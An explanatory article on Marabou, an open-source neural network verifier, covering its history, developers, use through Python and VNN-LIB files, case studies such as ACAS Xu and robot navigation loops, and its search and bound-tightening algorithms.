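# Marabou, an open-source verifier for neural networks

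## What Marabou is and who develops it

Marabou is an open-source neural network verifier, a program that checks whether a neural network can ever break a stated rule. A user supplies the network and the rule, and Marabou returns either an input on which the network breaks the rule or the verdict that no such input exists in the region the user specified. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, verification covers all the infinitely many inputs in that region. Researchers at Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published the first version in 2019. They published version 2.0 in 2024 with partners at four other institutions.

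### Networks, queries and verdicts

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another list, such as a score for each thing the image might show. It does this in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most important activation function here is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The neuron is called active in the first case and inactive in the second. If V is the list of values in one layer, the next layer holds ReLU(WV + B), where training has fixed the weights W and the constants B. The weighted sums are linear and easy to reason about, but the activation functions are nonlinear and cause nearly all the difficulty of verification.

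A query consists of a network and constraints on its inputs and outputs. Marabou searches for values of all the neurons that meet every constraint. If such values exist, it returns SAT (satisfiable) and the input. If none exist, it returns UNSAT. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper from which Marabou descends, gives a toy network with one input x, two hidden neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds the two. A query for an input between 0 and 1 that produces an output between 0.5 and 1 is SAT, with x = 0.5 as one example. Requiring an output of 1.5 or more from the same inputs makes the query UNSAT, because the output never exceeds 1 for those inputs.

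In practice, the query usually describes behavior that the user hopes is impossible. Suppose a classifier reads an image of a handwritten digit as a 7, and no slight change to the pixels should alter this, a property called local robustness. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a tutorial by one of the tool's developers, describes the general method, which is to search for an input x that meets the input condition and whose output violates the output condition. Here the input condition lets every pixel differ from the original by at most some small amount ε, and the output condition is violated if some other digit scores at least as high as 7. A SAT result comes with a counterexample, an altered image that can fool the classifier. UNSAT means that no image within ε of the original changes the answer, but it doesn't show whether the same is true around any other image.

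### Why the question is hard

If the state of every ReLU (active or inactive) were known, the query would reduce to linear programming, which means finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming usually also involves maximizing or minimizing some quantity, but a verifier can skip that. The standard algorithm, the simplex method, starts from a trial assignment and repairs out-of-range variables one at a time until all variables are within their limits or one provably cannot be repaired.

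To handle the either-or cases in the activation functions, Marabou also uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving, which determines whether a logical formula about numbers or other objects can be true. An SMT solver searches through the formula's logical alternatives and uses a specialized procedure, in this case simplex, to test whether the arithmetic constraints in each combination can all hold at once.

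The problem is the number of possible combinations. Some ReLUs need no guess, because their weighted sum stays on one side of zero throughout the input region. Each of the others can double the number of combinations, so n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^n, each requiring a separate linear program. For 300 undecided ReLUs, the limit is about 2 × 10^90.

A cleverer method would probably not remove this obstacle in general. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves it fast in every case. First, anyone can check a candidate input by running it through the network and testing the constraints. Second, they showed how to turn any 3-SAT puzzle, a classic NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses of the form "a or b or c", where each letter stands for a true-or-false variable or its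 negation, and solving it means making every clause true at once. The network represents true as 1, false as 0, and the negation of x as 1 − x. It computes each clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. The query requires the outputs of the n clauses to add up to n. Any input that satisfies it solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

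A network's inputs are real numbers, though, so a constraint has to force them to be 0 or 1. The paper's expression for this doesn't work, since x = 0.5 also satisfies it. A simple fix is to require max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0, which for x between 0 and 1 is true only at 0 and 1. Isac cites a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange alongside the original for the NP-completeness result.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

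NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Reluplex was developed in the hope that real networks would be easier to verify. Those networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, then under development, that advises an aircraft how to turn when another one comes near. Its original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified avionics. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five numbers (the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Two further quantities, the previous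 advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks is used.

Earlier certification work on the system had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even a very large number of simulations can still miss faults in encounters that were not simulated. Dedicated verifiers existed but could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

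Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extended the simplex method to let a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent. It repaired these inconsistencies as it went, and tried the active and inactive cases separately only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Katz and colleagues compared it with existing solvers on eight simple queries, all satisfiable, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. These general-purpose SMT solvers were at a disadvantage because they lacked direct support for ReLUs and used exact arithmetic, while Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but slightly inexact.

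The same researchers then checked ten rules that matter for flying. One rule was that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead in the situations they specified, and they proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another query produced an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table, a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulation. One rule failed on 35 networks, but this behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which the rule had not taken into account. Some queries did not finish within the time limit.

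The robustness tests of Reluplex used five arbitrarily chosen inputs to one ACAS Xu network. Around one input, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a counterexample within a distance of 0.05, but 609 seconds to prove there was none within 0.025. Around another, it took 6 seconds to prove there was none within 0.01 and about four hours to prove the same for 0.1, because a larger region usually leaves more ReLUs undecided.

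Reluplex was a proof of concept. In 2019 Katz, Huang and colleagues, in *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, presented a tool written from scratch, with these changes:

- Reluplex could handle only ReLUs. Marabou accepts piecewise-linear activation functions in general, meaning functions made of finitely many straight pieces. ReLU and maximum came built in, and programmers could add others.
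- Reluplex passed its linear constraints to GLPK, an open-source linear programming package. The constant translation back and forth cost time, and GLPK left little room for the adjustments a verifier needs, so the developers wrote a simplex core of their own.
- Reluplex deduced limits on a neuron's value from one constraint at a time. Marabou also uses the layout of the whole network, for example by expressing a hidden neuron's limits in terms of the network's inputs.
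- A divide-and-conquer mode gives a query a short time limit and, if that runs out, cuts the input region into smaller pieces and allows more time for each. Several processors can share the pieces.
- Users can load models from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and write their queries in Python.

The paper had 439 citations in Scopus by March 2026. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original system description is no longer accurate and that a newer search procedure has replaced Reluplex as the default.

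### The people and the money

The Reluplex paper has five authors, all listed at Stanford. By 2019 its first author, Guy Katz, was at the Hebrew University, and the first Marabou paper, published that year, has 13 authors from those two universities. The 2024 Marabou paper has 17 authors from six institutions, only five of whom also worked on the 2019 paper: Katz, Clark Barrett, Haoze Wu, Aleksandar Zeljić and Kyle Julian.

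Most of the newcomers brought research of their own that needed a verifier or improved one. Omri Isac at the Hebrew University and Min Zhang at East China Normal University worked with Katz and Barrett on proof certificates, records that let a separate program check an UNSAT result. Matthew Daggitt and Ekaterina Komendantskaya at Heriot-Watt University and Wen Kokke at the University of Strathclyde work on Vehicle, a language that lets engineers state a property in the terms of their own problem instead of as limits on normalised vectors. Marabou is Vehicle's default verifier and the only one its *Verifier Backends* page lists as supported. Teruhiro Tagomori, of the company NRI Secure, contributed to work on robustness to realistic changes in images, such as a change of weather. Others at the two founding universities have used Marabou to find infinite loops in robot controllers, to explain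 a network's decisions, and to prune networks while provably keeping their output within a set margin. Many of Marabou's features were first added because a particular paper needed them, which helps explain why it has such a wide range.

Grants pay for much of Marabou's development. Assured Autonomy's *Marabou* page lists the earlier funders, including the US defence research agency DARPA, the Federal Aviation Administration, the US National Science Foundation, American-Israeli and Israeli science foundations, Ford, Intel, Siemens and General Electric. In 2024 Wu and colleagues thanked several of these again, including Ford and the science foundations, and also thanked the European Research Council, the British and Chinese research councils, and two Stanford centres, one for AI safety and one for human-centred AI.

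### The licence, the code and how to contribute

Marabou is released under the modified BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The README of Marabou's first repository recommends building the tool with Gurobi for the best performance. Gurobi requires a separate licence, which is free for academics. Without Gurobi, Marabou uses its own simplex core.

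Katz first kept the code in his personal GitHub account. That copy still exists but directs visitors to a shared repository, NeuralNetworkVerification/Marabou, which holds the latest version. Marabou runs on Linux and macOS; the developers have dropped support for Windows. Python users can install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI) with the command "pip install maraboupy". An older package, maraboupy-neuralnetworkverification, is also available, but it is the wrong one to install because its only release is version 0.0.0 from February 2021, according to piwheels' *maraboupy-NeuralNetworkVerification* page.

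Figures from the open-source index Ecosyste.ms suggest that Marabou has a small academic team and an active circle of users. In spring 2024, the index's *maraboupy-neuralnetworkverification* page counted 1,094 commits (individual changes to the code) by 46 people, with a distribution score that implies one person made about half of them. Activity had increased by that September, when *GitHub / NeuralNetworkVerification / Marabou issue stats* showed 176 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), 104 of them from the previous twelve months. Automated accounts had filed 40 of the 176. Over the same twelve months, 32 people had reported problems or asked questions, and issues took an average of 21 days to close, compared with ten months over the project's whole history.

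Outsiders can contribute to Marabou by opening an issue or a pull request on GitHub, and the Python documentation includes a developer's guide. According to the README, contributors should include tests with their code. Unit tests cover single components, and system tests cover a complete use of the tool. A regression test consists of a network, a property if one is needed, and the expected result, SAT or UNSAT. The developers group regression tests by running time, and the two fastest groups run automatically on every pull request, along with the unit and system tests.

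### The project in 2026

Marabou is still being developed, and part of that work has moved to Amherst College in Massachusetts with Haoze Wu, first author of the 2024 paper. Wu finished a doctorate under Barrett at Stanford that year and is now an assistant professor at Amherst. In July 2026, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the most recent version of Marabou with a new way of choosing which ReLU to split on, described in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. Liam Davis, the first author, is an Amherst undergraduate, and Wu, Katz and Barrett are among the co-authors. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), from the same month, also uses Marabou as a test bed, along with α-β-CROWN, a rival verifier that runs on graphics processors.

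In 2026, Isac taught Marabou to newcomers at LogicNN, a July workshop on logical methods for neural networks, and in Graz on 15 September. Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), in *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, list the Graz session as one of three tutorials on a day shared by two verification conferences. In the July slides, Isac calls Marabou a mature verifier and includes an industrial case study on a wildfire detection system among its applications. The slides also link to the official Python documentation, which Isac marks as "outdated". Newcomers are therefore better off starting with the slides and the accompanying public repository of exercises, and treating the older examples with some caution.

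## Putting a question to Marabou

To query Marabou, a user installs the tool, loads a network, constrains its inputs and outputs, and starts the solver. The commands are short, but choosing constraints that capture the user's actual concern takes more thought.

### Installing the tool

The quickest way to get Marabou is to install the Python package maraboupy with pip. Users who want to link Gurobi or change the code can build Marabou from source. Isac's steps are to clone the GitHub repository, make a folder called "build" inside it, and run "cmake .." and then "cmake --build ." from that folder. CMake, a program that manages compilation, produces an executable called Marabou and, by default, the Python library. According to Marabou's documentation, the user must then add the repository's main folder to PYTHONPATH, the list of places where Python looks for code.

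The same documentation still gives build instructions for Windows, but the version 2.0 paper by Wu and colleagues omits Windows. Windows users therefore need a Linux environment, such as a virtual machine.

### A first query in Python

Wu and colleagues illustrate the Python interface with a small question about a network in an ONNX file. Can its first output be at most half its second output when its first input is at least 0.1? With the variables renamed and comments added, the core of their code is:

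```python
net = Marabou.read_onnx("model.onnx")             # load the network
x, y = net.inputVars[0], net.outputVars[0]        # name inputs and outputs
net.addConstraint(Var(x[0]) >= 0.1)               # condition on the input
net.addConstraint(Var(y[0]) <= 0.5 * Var(y[1]))   # condition on the outputs
net.solve()                                       # start the search
```

Python counts from zero, so x[0] is the first input. Here UNSAT would mean that the first output is more than half the second whenever the first input is at least 0.1. The example sets no upper limit on the first input and no limits on the others. A real query should set these limits, because otherwise a counterexample may contain values that no sensor could produce.

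A lower-level interface works with numbered variables. The user sets the bound of 0.1 directly, rewrites the output condition as y₀ − 0.5y₁ ≤ 0, and enters the coefficients 1 and −0.5 and the constant 0. The user can also build a network from scratch by declaring the number of variables, adding an equation for each weighted sum, and linking pairs of variables with calls such as addReluConstraint. C++ programs can do the same.

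### Files or code

A standard query doesn't require Python. The command "./Marabou network.onnx property.vnnlib" takes the network from an ONNX file and the constraints from a VNN-LIB file. In VNN-LIB the operator comes first, so the input condition above becomes (assert (>= X_0 0.1)). Marabou also reads its own older property format. It accepts networks in two older formats, NNet and TensorFlow's, but its developers expect to phase these two out.

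Files are the better choice when the network exports cleanly to ONNX and the property concerns only its inputs and outputs. Other verifiers can read the same files, so a user can check a surprising result with another tool. Code is better when the network or the property doesn't fit the formats. PyTorch, for instance, cannot save quantised networks (which replace floating-point arithmetic with integers) as standard ONNX, but a user can write out the rounding and clipping by hand. Code also gives access to hidden neurons, so a user can require a particular ReLU to be active by setting the lower bound of its input to zero.

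A new version of the file format removes some of these limits. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that version 1.0 had no formal syntax, and that solvers ended up reading incompatible variants of it. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, each of them an array of numbers. Version 2.0 adds:

- several networks in one query, with a way to declare that two of them are the same network or share a structure, so that a solver can reuse what it deduces about one for the other
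- several inputs and outputs per network, such as an image together with its metadata
- constraints on hidden layers
- declared number types, including a "real" type that permits a solver to ignore floating-point rounding

It is unclear whether Marabou reads version 2.0 yet. Roy and colleagues report that the teams behind several leading solvers have committed to supporting it, but don't name the teams. In slides from July 2026, Isac mentions the update but doesn't list it among Marabou's inputs. For now, version 1.0 files are the safe choice.

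### Which networks fit

Weighted sums and convolutions are linear in a trained network, so any number of them will fit. The limits come from the other operations. Wu and colleagues list twelve types of constraint that Marabou 2.0 supports:

| Constraint | Meaning | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | exact |
| Leaky ReLU | x if positive, a small multiple of x if negative | exact |
| Max | the largest of several values | exact |
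| Absolute value | x without its sign | exact |
| Sign | 1 or −1, depending on the sign of x | exact |
| Round | the nearest whole number | exact |
| Clip | x, held between two limits | exact |
| Disjunction | at least one of several sets of linear constraints holds | exact |
| Sigmoid | a smooth curve from 0 to 1 | refined step by step |
| Tanh | a smooth curve from −1 to 1 | refined step by step |
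| Softmax | turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1 | relaxed only |
| Bilinear | the product of two variables | relaxed only |

The eight exact types are piecewise-linear, so Marabou can settle them by examining their pieces. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so Marabou starts with a relaxation and tightens it as needed. For softmax and products, it has only the relaxation. An UNSAT verdict still holds for these, because the relaxation contains everything the real network can do, but an apparent solution may be false, and Marabou has no exact procedure for deciding whether it is.

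A user can sometimes avoid the difficult functions. A softmax at the end of a classifier doesn't change which score is highest, so the user can leave it out of a query about the winning class. A final tanh always rises with its input, so a limit on its output can be restated as a limit on its input.

### From a worry to a query

In *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) had to make several translations, including one of a tanh, which the version of Marabou they used did not support. Their network steers an aircraft around another one and back to its course. Cofer (2023) labels it a Boeing network in slides. It learned by trial and error in simulation, and engineers had already tested it in flight with two aeroplanes. It has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each, and one output, a turn rate between −3 and 3 degrees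 per second.

The rule was that the aircraft must stay at least 2,000 metres apart. Proving this for a whole flight would require analysing the network together with the aircraft's motion, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. Liu and colleagues therefore asked only whether, at a moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, the network can choose a turn that brings them closer.

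For two aircraft flying at the same speed v, the distance changes at the rate v(cos(β − ψ) − cos(β − ωΔt)). Here β is the angle to the intruder, ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, ω is the turn rate, and Δt is one second. Between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle has a smaller cosine, so the distance shrinks exactly when ωΔt is greater than ψ. This condition is linear, so Marabou can handle it. The researchers limited ψ to between −3 and 3 degrees, because outside that range no permitted turn changes the outcome. They sampled intruder angles from 0 to 180 degrees, and Marabou found a violation at each.

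They also described six encounters in which a pilot would know what to do, such as a head-on approach, and in five the network did not do what they expected. They attributed this to the training simulation, which rarely reached such critical situations. But Cofer reports that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres.

Some failures involve a sequence of decisions, each of which looks harmless by itself. For example, a robot that keeps turning left and right without moving forward will never reach its target. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues looked for such loops in controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a small research robot. Each controller has nine inputs: seven laser distance readings, the angle to the target, and the distance to it. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and chooses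 between moving forward, turning left and turning right.

To find a loop of k steps, the query chains k copies of the controller together. Each copy receives the readings that result from the previous copy's decision, and the last state must equal the first. Because the controller is deterministic, a robot that returns to the same state will repeat itself forever. The robot has no map, so the query could let an obstacle vanish between two steps. The researchers solved this by spacing the laser beams 30 degrees apart, the same angle as one turn. After a right turn the readings l₁ to l₇ become l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new. A left-right loop needs two copies, and a full spin needs 360/30 = 12.

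Amir and colleagues trained 780 controllers, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training, and checked each for three kinds of loop and three kinds of avoidable collision. All but two failed at least one check, and 619 could enter the left-right loop. Single-step queries usually took seconds and two-step queries took minutes. The 12-step queries often ran for hours, and they were the only ones to time out, making up 9.6% of the 4,680 queries that way. A gradient-based attack, which follows the slope of the network's output towards a violation, found 1,421 collision cases, compared with Marabou's 2,126.

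The high failure rate is compatible with a 96% success rate because the two figures measure different things. A SAT verdict means that at least one set of sensor readings causes the failure, however rare those readings may be. The researchers reproduced such failures on a real robot. They also measured caution by using repeated queries to find, to within a centimetre, how far away an obstacle must be before the robot will move forward. Of the two controllers that passed every check, one needed twice as much room as the other.

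Fairness concerns can also be written as queries. Decima is a network that chooses what a shared computing cluster does next by scoring every stage of work that is ready to run and picking the highest. A scheduler is strategy-proof if users can never jump the queue by exaggerating their needs. Simple schedulers such as first-in-first-out are strategy-proof by design, but a trained network might not be. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) started with lists of jobs on which Decima picks another user's work over a particular user's job. They let that user raise the job's estimated duration and number of tasks by up to a set factor, without lowering the average duration per task. The query was whether any stage of that job could then get the highest score.

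Decima's network passes messages between related stages. This is hard to express in ONNX and unrolls into more than 100 layers, so the researchers encoded the network by hand. The property held for the vast majority of the job lists they examined, but exaggerating did help on some. Each proof covers one job list and the exaggerations allowed on it.

Marabou can also help explain a decision. Suppose a classifier reads an image as a 7, and a user wants to know which pixels determine that answer. The user can fix some pixels, let the others vary within a set range, and query Marabou to check whether the answer can change. An UNSAT result proves that the fixed pixels are enough. A procedure can then free the fixed pixels one at a time, leaving each one free if the result is UNSAT and fixing it again if the result is SAT. No pixel in the final set can be dropped, though a different order might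 give a smaller set. If a query times out, the procedure can keep that pixel fixed. The explanation may then be larger than necessary, but it is still correct. VeriX, a method published by Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett in 2023, queries Marabou repeatedly in this way. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels can require 784 queries. Related work has applied the idea to text and to robot navigation.

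In other cases the user has to extend the network before verifying it. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an airborne wildfire detector, done with the Israeli company Elbit Systems. The published experiments used α-β-CROWN, not Marabou, but the method works with any verifier that supports the networks and files involved. The network compares two infrared frames of 25 by 25 pixels and returns a score, and the system raises an alert if the score is high enough.

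One rule was that a stronger fire should never lower the score. Separate limits on 1,250 pixel values cannot express this, since they would also allow patterns that look nothing like a fire. Refaeli and colleagues added a linear layer in front of the network. The layer takes a single number s and outputs the background plus s times a fire pattern. They queried Marabou for an s between 1 and 2 that gives a lower score than s = 1. Each of the 2,011 queries finished within about five minutes. The rule held for 1,134 samples and failed for 877.

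Another rule was that differences in blur between sensors should not hide a fire. The manufacturer's blur formula contains operations that verifiers cannot handle, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate it and connected that network to the detector. The combined network has four inputs: two for the fire's position within a pixel, one for blur and one for intensity. With a limit of four hours per query, the verifier proved the rule in 548 cases and found counterexamples in 212, but 1,251 cases timed out. (These add up to 2,011, although the paper's description of the experiment gives 1,698.) The proofs apply to the approximation of the blur, whose measured error was below the sensor's noise.

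### How a question goes wrong

The most common mistake is to enter the rule itself instead of its negation. Amir and colleagues describe a toy network whose output should always be below 7. The correct query is for an output of 7 or more, and it is SAT because the input (0, 2) produces 22. A query for an output below 7 would be SAT if even one input satisfied the rule, so the result wouldn't show whether every input does.

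Negating a compound rule takes more care. The robustness rule for an image of a 7 fails if any of the nine other digits matches or beats 7, so the user needs either one query with a disjunction or nine separate queries. If the user enters the nine conditions together, Marabou looks for an image on which all nine digits match or beat 7. UNSAT would then rule out only that case, and a single digit could still match or beat 7 on some image.

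Most networks take normalised inputs, so units can cause errors. The collision-avoidance network, for example, receives headings between −1 and 1. If 1 stands for 180 degrees, then 3 degrees is about 0.017. If a user enters 3 as a lower bound along with the proper range of −1 to 1, no input can satisfy both, and Marabou will return UNSAT whatever the network computes. Users can catch this mistake by first running the query without the output condition, which should return SAT.

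The region can also be the wrong size. If it covers less variation than the sensor's ordinary noise, a proof gives little assurance about the network in use. If it is too large, the counterexamples may be inputs that cannot occur in practice. In the aircraft study, the distance from the planned route equals the distance from the starting point times the sine of an angle. Treating these three inputs as independent would allow impossible positions. Liu and colleagues fixed the angle in each query, which made the relation linear.

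Sometimes the query is correct but weaker than the rule. The wildfire query compares every intensity only with the original, so it would miss a score that rises and then falls back without dropping below its starting point. Comparing any two intensities requires two copies of the network in one query. Roy and colleagues list this as one use for declaring two networks equal.

### From engineering terms to normalised numbers

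Many of these mistakes arise when people translate rules by hand from metres and degrees into normalised numbers. Wu and colleagues call the gap between the original units and the normalised numbers the embedding gap. With the Vehicle language, an engineer can write the conversion once and state every rule in the original units. Vehicle then produces the queries and passes them to Marabou. Vehicle's developers chose Marabou because it accepts a wider range of constraints than more specialised tools. According to Vehicle's documentation, they rejected α-β-CROWN in April 2023 because of its limited compatibility and lack of versioned releases.

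Vehicle also connects verifiers with theorem provers such as Agda, which check mathematical proofs. A theorem prover can show that a whole system is safe provided its network obeys a certain rule, but it is poor at checking whether the network obeys it. Marabou can do that check, though it wasn't designed to reason about the rest of the system. Vehicle lets an engineer state the rule once and use it in both tools.

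## How Marabou searches for an answer

To answer a query, Marabou first simplifies it and narrows the range of each variable, such as a neuron's value. Then it searches for values that satisfy the query. If the activation functions make these hard to find, Marabou splits the query into cases. When it finds that a case is impossible, it backtracks and tries another.

### The engine and its main loop

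A class called Engine runs this process. In version 2.0, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the Engine has four parts:

- The Preprocessor simplifies the query.
- The Network-level Reasoner stores the layout of the layers and uses it to tighten bounds.
- The SMT Solver searches for an assignment and makes the case splits.
- An interface passes linear programs to Gurobi, if the user has it.

Two other modules work on top of the Engine. The Multi-thread Manager runs several Engines in parallel, and the CEGAR Solver refines the relaxations of sigmoid and tanh.

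The Preprocessor carries known limits from one constraint to the next, which settles the state of some ReLUs before the search begins. It also merges variables that must be equal and removes constants. Tightening the limits could be a bottleneck in the first version, but a better data structure has made it about 60 times faster.

The search is easiest to understand from the 2019 version. Its main loop repeatedly applied the first of these rules that fitted the situation:

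1. If Marabou has already repaired the same piecewise-linear constraint more than a set number of times, split on that constraint.
2. If the current case is impossible, for example because a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, undo an earlier split and try the alternative. If there is no split to undo, return UNSAT.
3. If the assignment violates a linear constraint, take a simplex step.
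4. If it violates a piecewise-linear constraint, try to repair that constraint.
5. Otherwise, return SAT.

Marabou therefore repairs a ReLU only when all the linear constraints hold. The repair may break one of those constraints again, which sends the loop back to rule 3, but rule 1 keeps this from going on forever.

The loop contains no code specific to ReLU. Each type of piecewise-linear constraint supplies its own version of four main methods:

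- **satisfied()** checks the current values. For y = ReLU(x), x = 3 and y = 3 pass, while x = −5 and y = 3 fail.
- **getPossibleFixes()** proposes repairs. For x = −5 and y = 3, it can propose setting x to 3 or y to 0.
- **getCaseSplits()** lists the linear cases. For y = max(x₁, x₂), either y = x₁ and x₁ ≥ x₂, or y = x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁.
- **getEntailedTightenings()** deduces narrower bounds. For y = ReLU(x), the limits x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 7 imply y ≤ 5.

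### Splits as changes of bounds

Adding an equation in the middle of a search is slow, because the simplex engine must then recompute its whole table of equations. Version 2.0 avoids this by adding every equation the search will need during preprocessing, before the search begins. For a ReLU with input b and output f, *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the extra equation as a = f − b, where a is a new variable that can't be negative. To make the ReLU active, Marabou sets the upper bound of a to zero, which forces f to equal b. To make it inactive, Marabou sets the upper bound of f to zero.

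A split now changes only bounds, and backtracking restores the old ones. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. It also saves a lot of memory because Marabou no longer stores a copy of the table at every split.

### A worked example

The following query is small enough to solve by hand. It illustrates the method and is not a trace of the program, which might take a shorter route. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 1 and 2, and the network computes:

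- v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- v₂ = ReLU(−2v₁)
- v₃ = ReLU(v₁)
- y = v₂ + 2v₃

Marabou first tightens the bounds. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so v₁ is undecided and its output lies between 0 and 1. The input of v₂ then lies between −2 and 0, so v₂ is inactive. The input of v₃ is never negative, so v₃ is active and equals v₁. Only one of the three ReLUs is still undecided, which leaves two cases instead of eight, and y equals 2v₁.

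Suppose the query requires y ≥ 0.5. It is SAT: at the input (2, 1), v₁ is 1 and y is 2.

If we add the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂, the difference x₁ − x₂ can no longer be positive, so v₁ and y are always 0 and the query is UNSAT. Bound tightening that processes one constraint at a time can't detect this. The new constraint doesn't narrow the range of either input, so the computed bounds on x₁ − x₂ stay at −1 and 1.

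With those limits, the relaxation replaces v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with three linear constraints: v₁ ≥ 0, v₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, and v₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. (For a ReLU with output f and input b between l and u, the last one is f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).) The point x₁ = x₂ = 1.5 with v₁ = 0.5 and y = 1 satisfies all of them, but the real network outputs 0 for that input, so the relaxation alone can't settle the query.

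Splitting on v₁ settles the query. If v₁ is inactive, it is 0, so y is 0. If v₁ is active, it equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0, so y is again 0. Both cases contradict y ≥ 0.5, so the answer is UNSAT.

### DeepSoI, the default search

Before it splits, Marabou 2.0 tries to find a solution with a procedure called DeepSoI (SoI stands for "sum of infeasibilities"). DeepSoI starts from a solution to the relaxation and tries to reduce the total amount by which it violates the activation functions. DeepSoI replaced the Reluplex procedure, whose repairs could cycle until a split interrupted them.

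*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) defines the violation of a ReLU with input b and output f as min(f − b, f). Here f − b is the error if the ReLU should be active, and f is the error if it should be inactive. Neither can be negative within the relaxation, so the violations sum to zero only when every ReLU is exact, which gives a genuine solution.

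In the worked example, the violation is min(v₁, v₁ − (x₁ − x₂)). When x₁ ≤ x₂, the second term is at least as large as v₁, so the violation equals v₁. Since y ≥ 0.5 requires v₁ to be at least 0.25, the violation can't reach zero and there is no solution. Without the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂, the violation can reach zero, for instance at (x₁, x₂) = (2, 1).

The simplex method can't minimise this total directly, because the minimum of two terms isn't linear. DeepSoI therefore chooses one of the two terms for each ReLU and minimises the resulting linear sum. If the result is above zero, it picks a ReLU at random, swaps its term for the other one and minimises again. It always keeps a swap that lowers the total and sometimes keeps one that raises it, which helps it escape local minima. With the settings in the 2022 paper, the chance of keeping a swap that adds d to the total is e^(−10d), or about 37%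 for an increase of 0.1. After two rejected swaps, DeepSoI stops and Marabou splits.

The example has only two possible sums, so trying both would prove UNSAT without any split. With hundreds of undecided ReLUs, there are far too many sums to try, so Marabou usually has to prove UNSAT by splitting and tightening bounds.

The 2022 experiments used 990 queries about image classifiers and three networks that help aircraft taxi, with a time limit of one hour per query. Marabou solved 711 queries with DeepSoI and 463 without it, using the same starting bounds and branching heuristic in both cases.

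### Tightening the bounds

Tighter bounds settle more ReLUs before a split, but they take longer to compute. Interval propagation is the fastest method. It calculates each neuron's range from the ranges of the neurons before it, ignoring how those neurons are related. For example, with x₁ and x₂ still between 1 and 2, x₁ + x₂ lies between 2 and 4, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. If the next neuron adds these two, interval propagation gives a range of 1 to 5. Symbolic propagation keeps the formula for each neuron, so the sum simplifies to 2x₁, which gives the correct range of 2 to 4.

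An undecided ReLU has no single linear formula, so DeepPoly, a method closely related to CROWN, places one linear function below it and another above it, then traces both back through the earlier layers. Marabou uses DeepPoly by default and reruns it at each new search state. Four of the seven bound-tightening methods in version 2.0 solve linear or mixed-integer programs and need an external solver. They are worth considering when DeepPoly leaves many ReLUs undecided and the search keeps timing out.

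All these methods bound each ReLU separately, so they lose some information about how ReLUs behave together. Bounding them jointly gives tighter results but is slow. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (May 2026), Shmuel and Katz tried a compromise in Marabou, computing joint bounds for only two or three selected neurons at a time. In their small demonstration, DeepPoly put an output between −0.15 and 40.1, while the joint bounds put it between 0.1 and 26.1, which was enough to prove that the output is never negative.

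On 344 robustness queries, with almost four hours allowed for each, the modified version solved 301 and ordinary Marabou solved 202. A version that bounded nearly all neurons jointly solved only 94. Much of the gain over ordinary Marabou came from one network, on which the number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On another network, the modified and ordinary versions each solved 18 of 36. The method is used only in the first round of tightening, because repeating it at every split would take too long.

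### Using Gurobi

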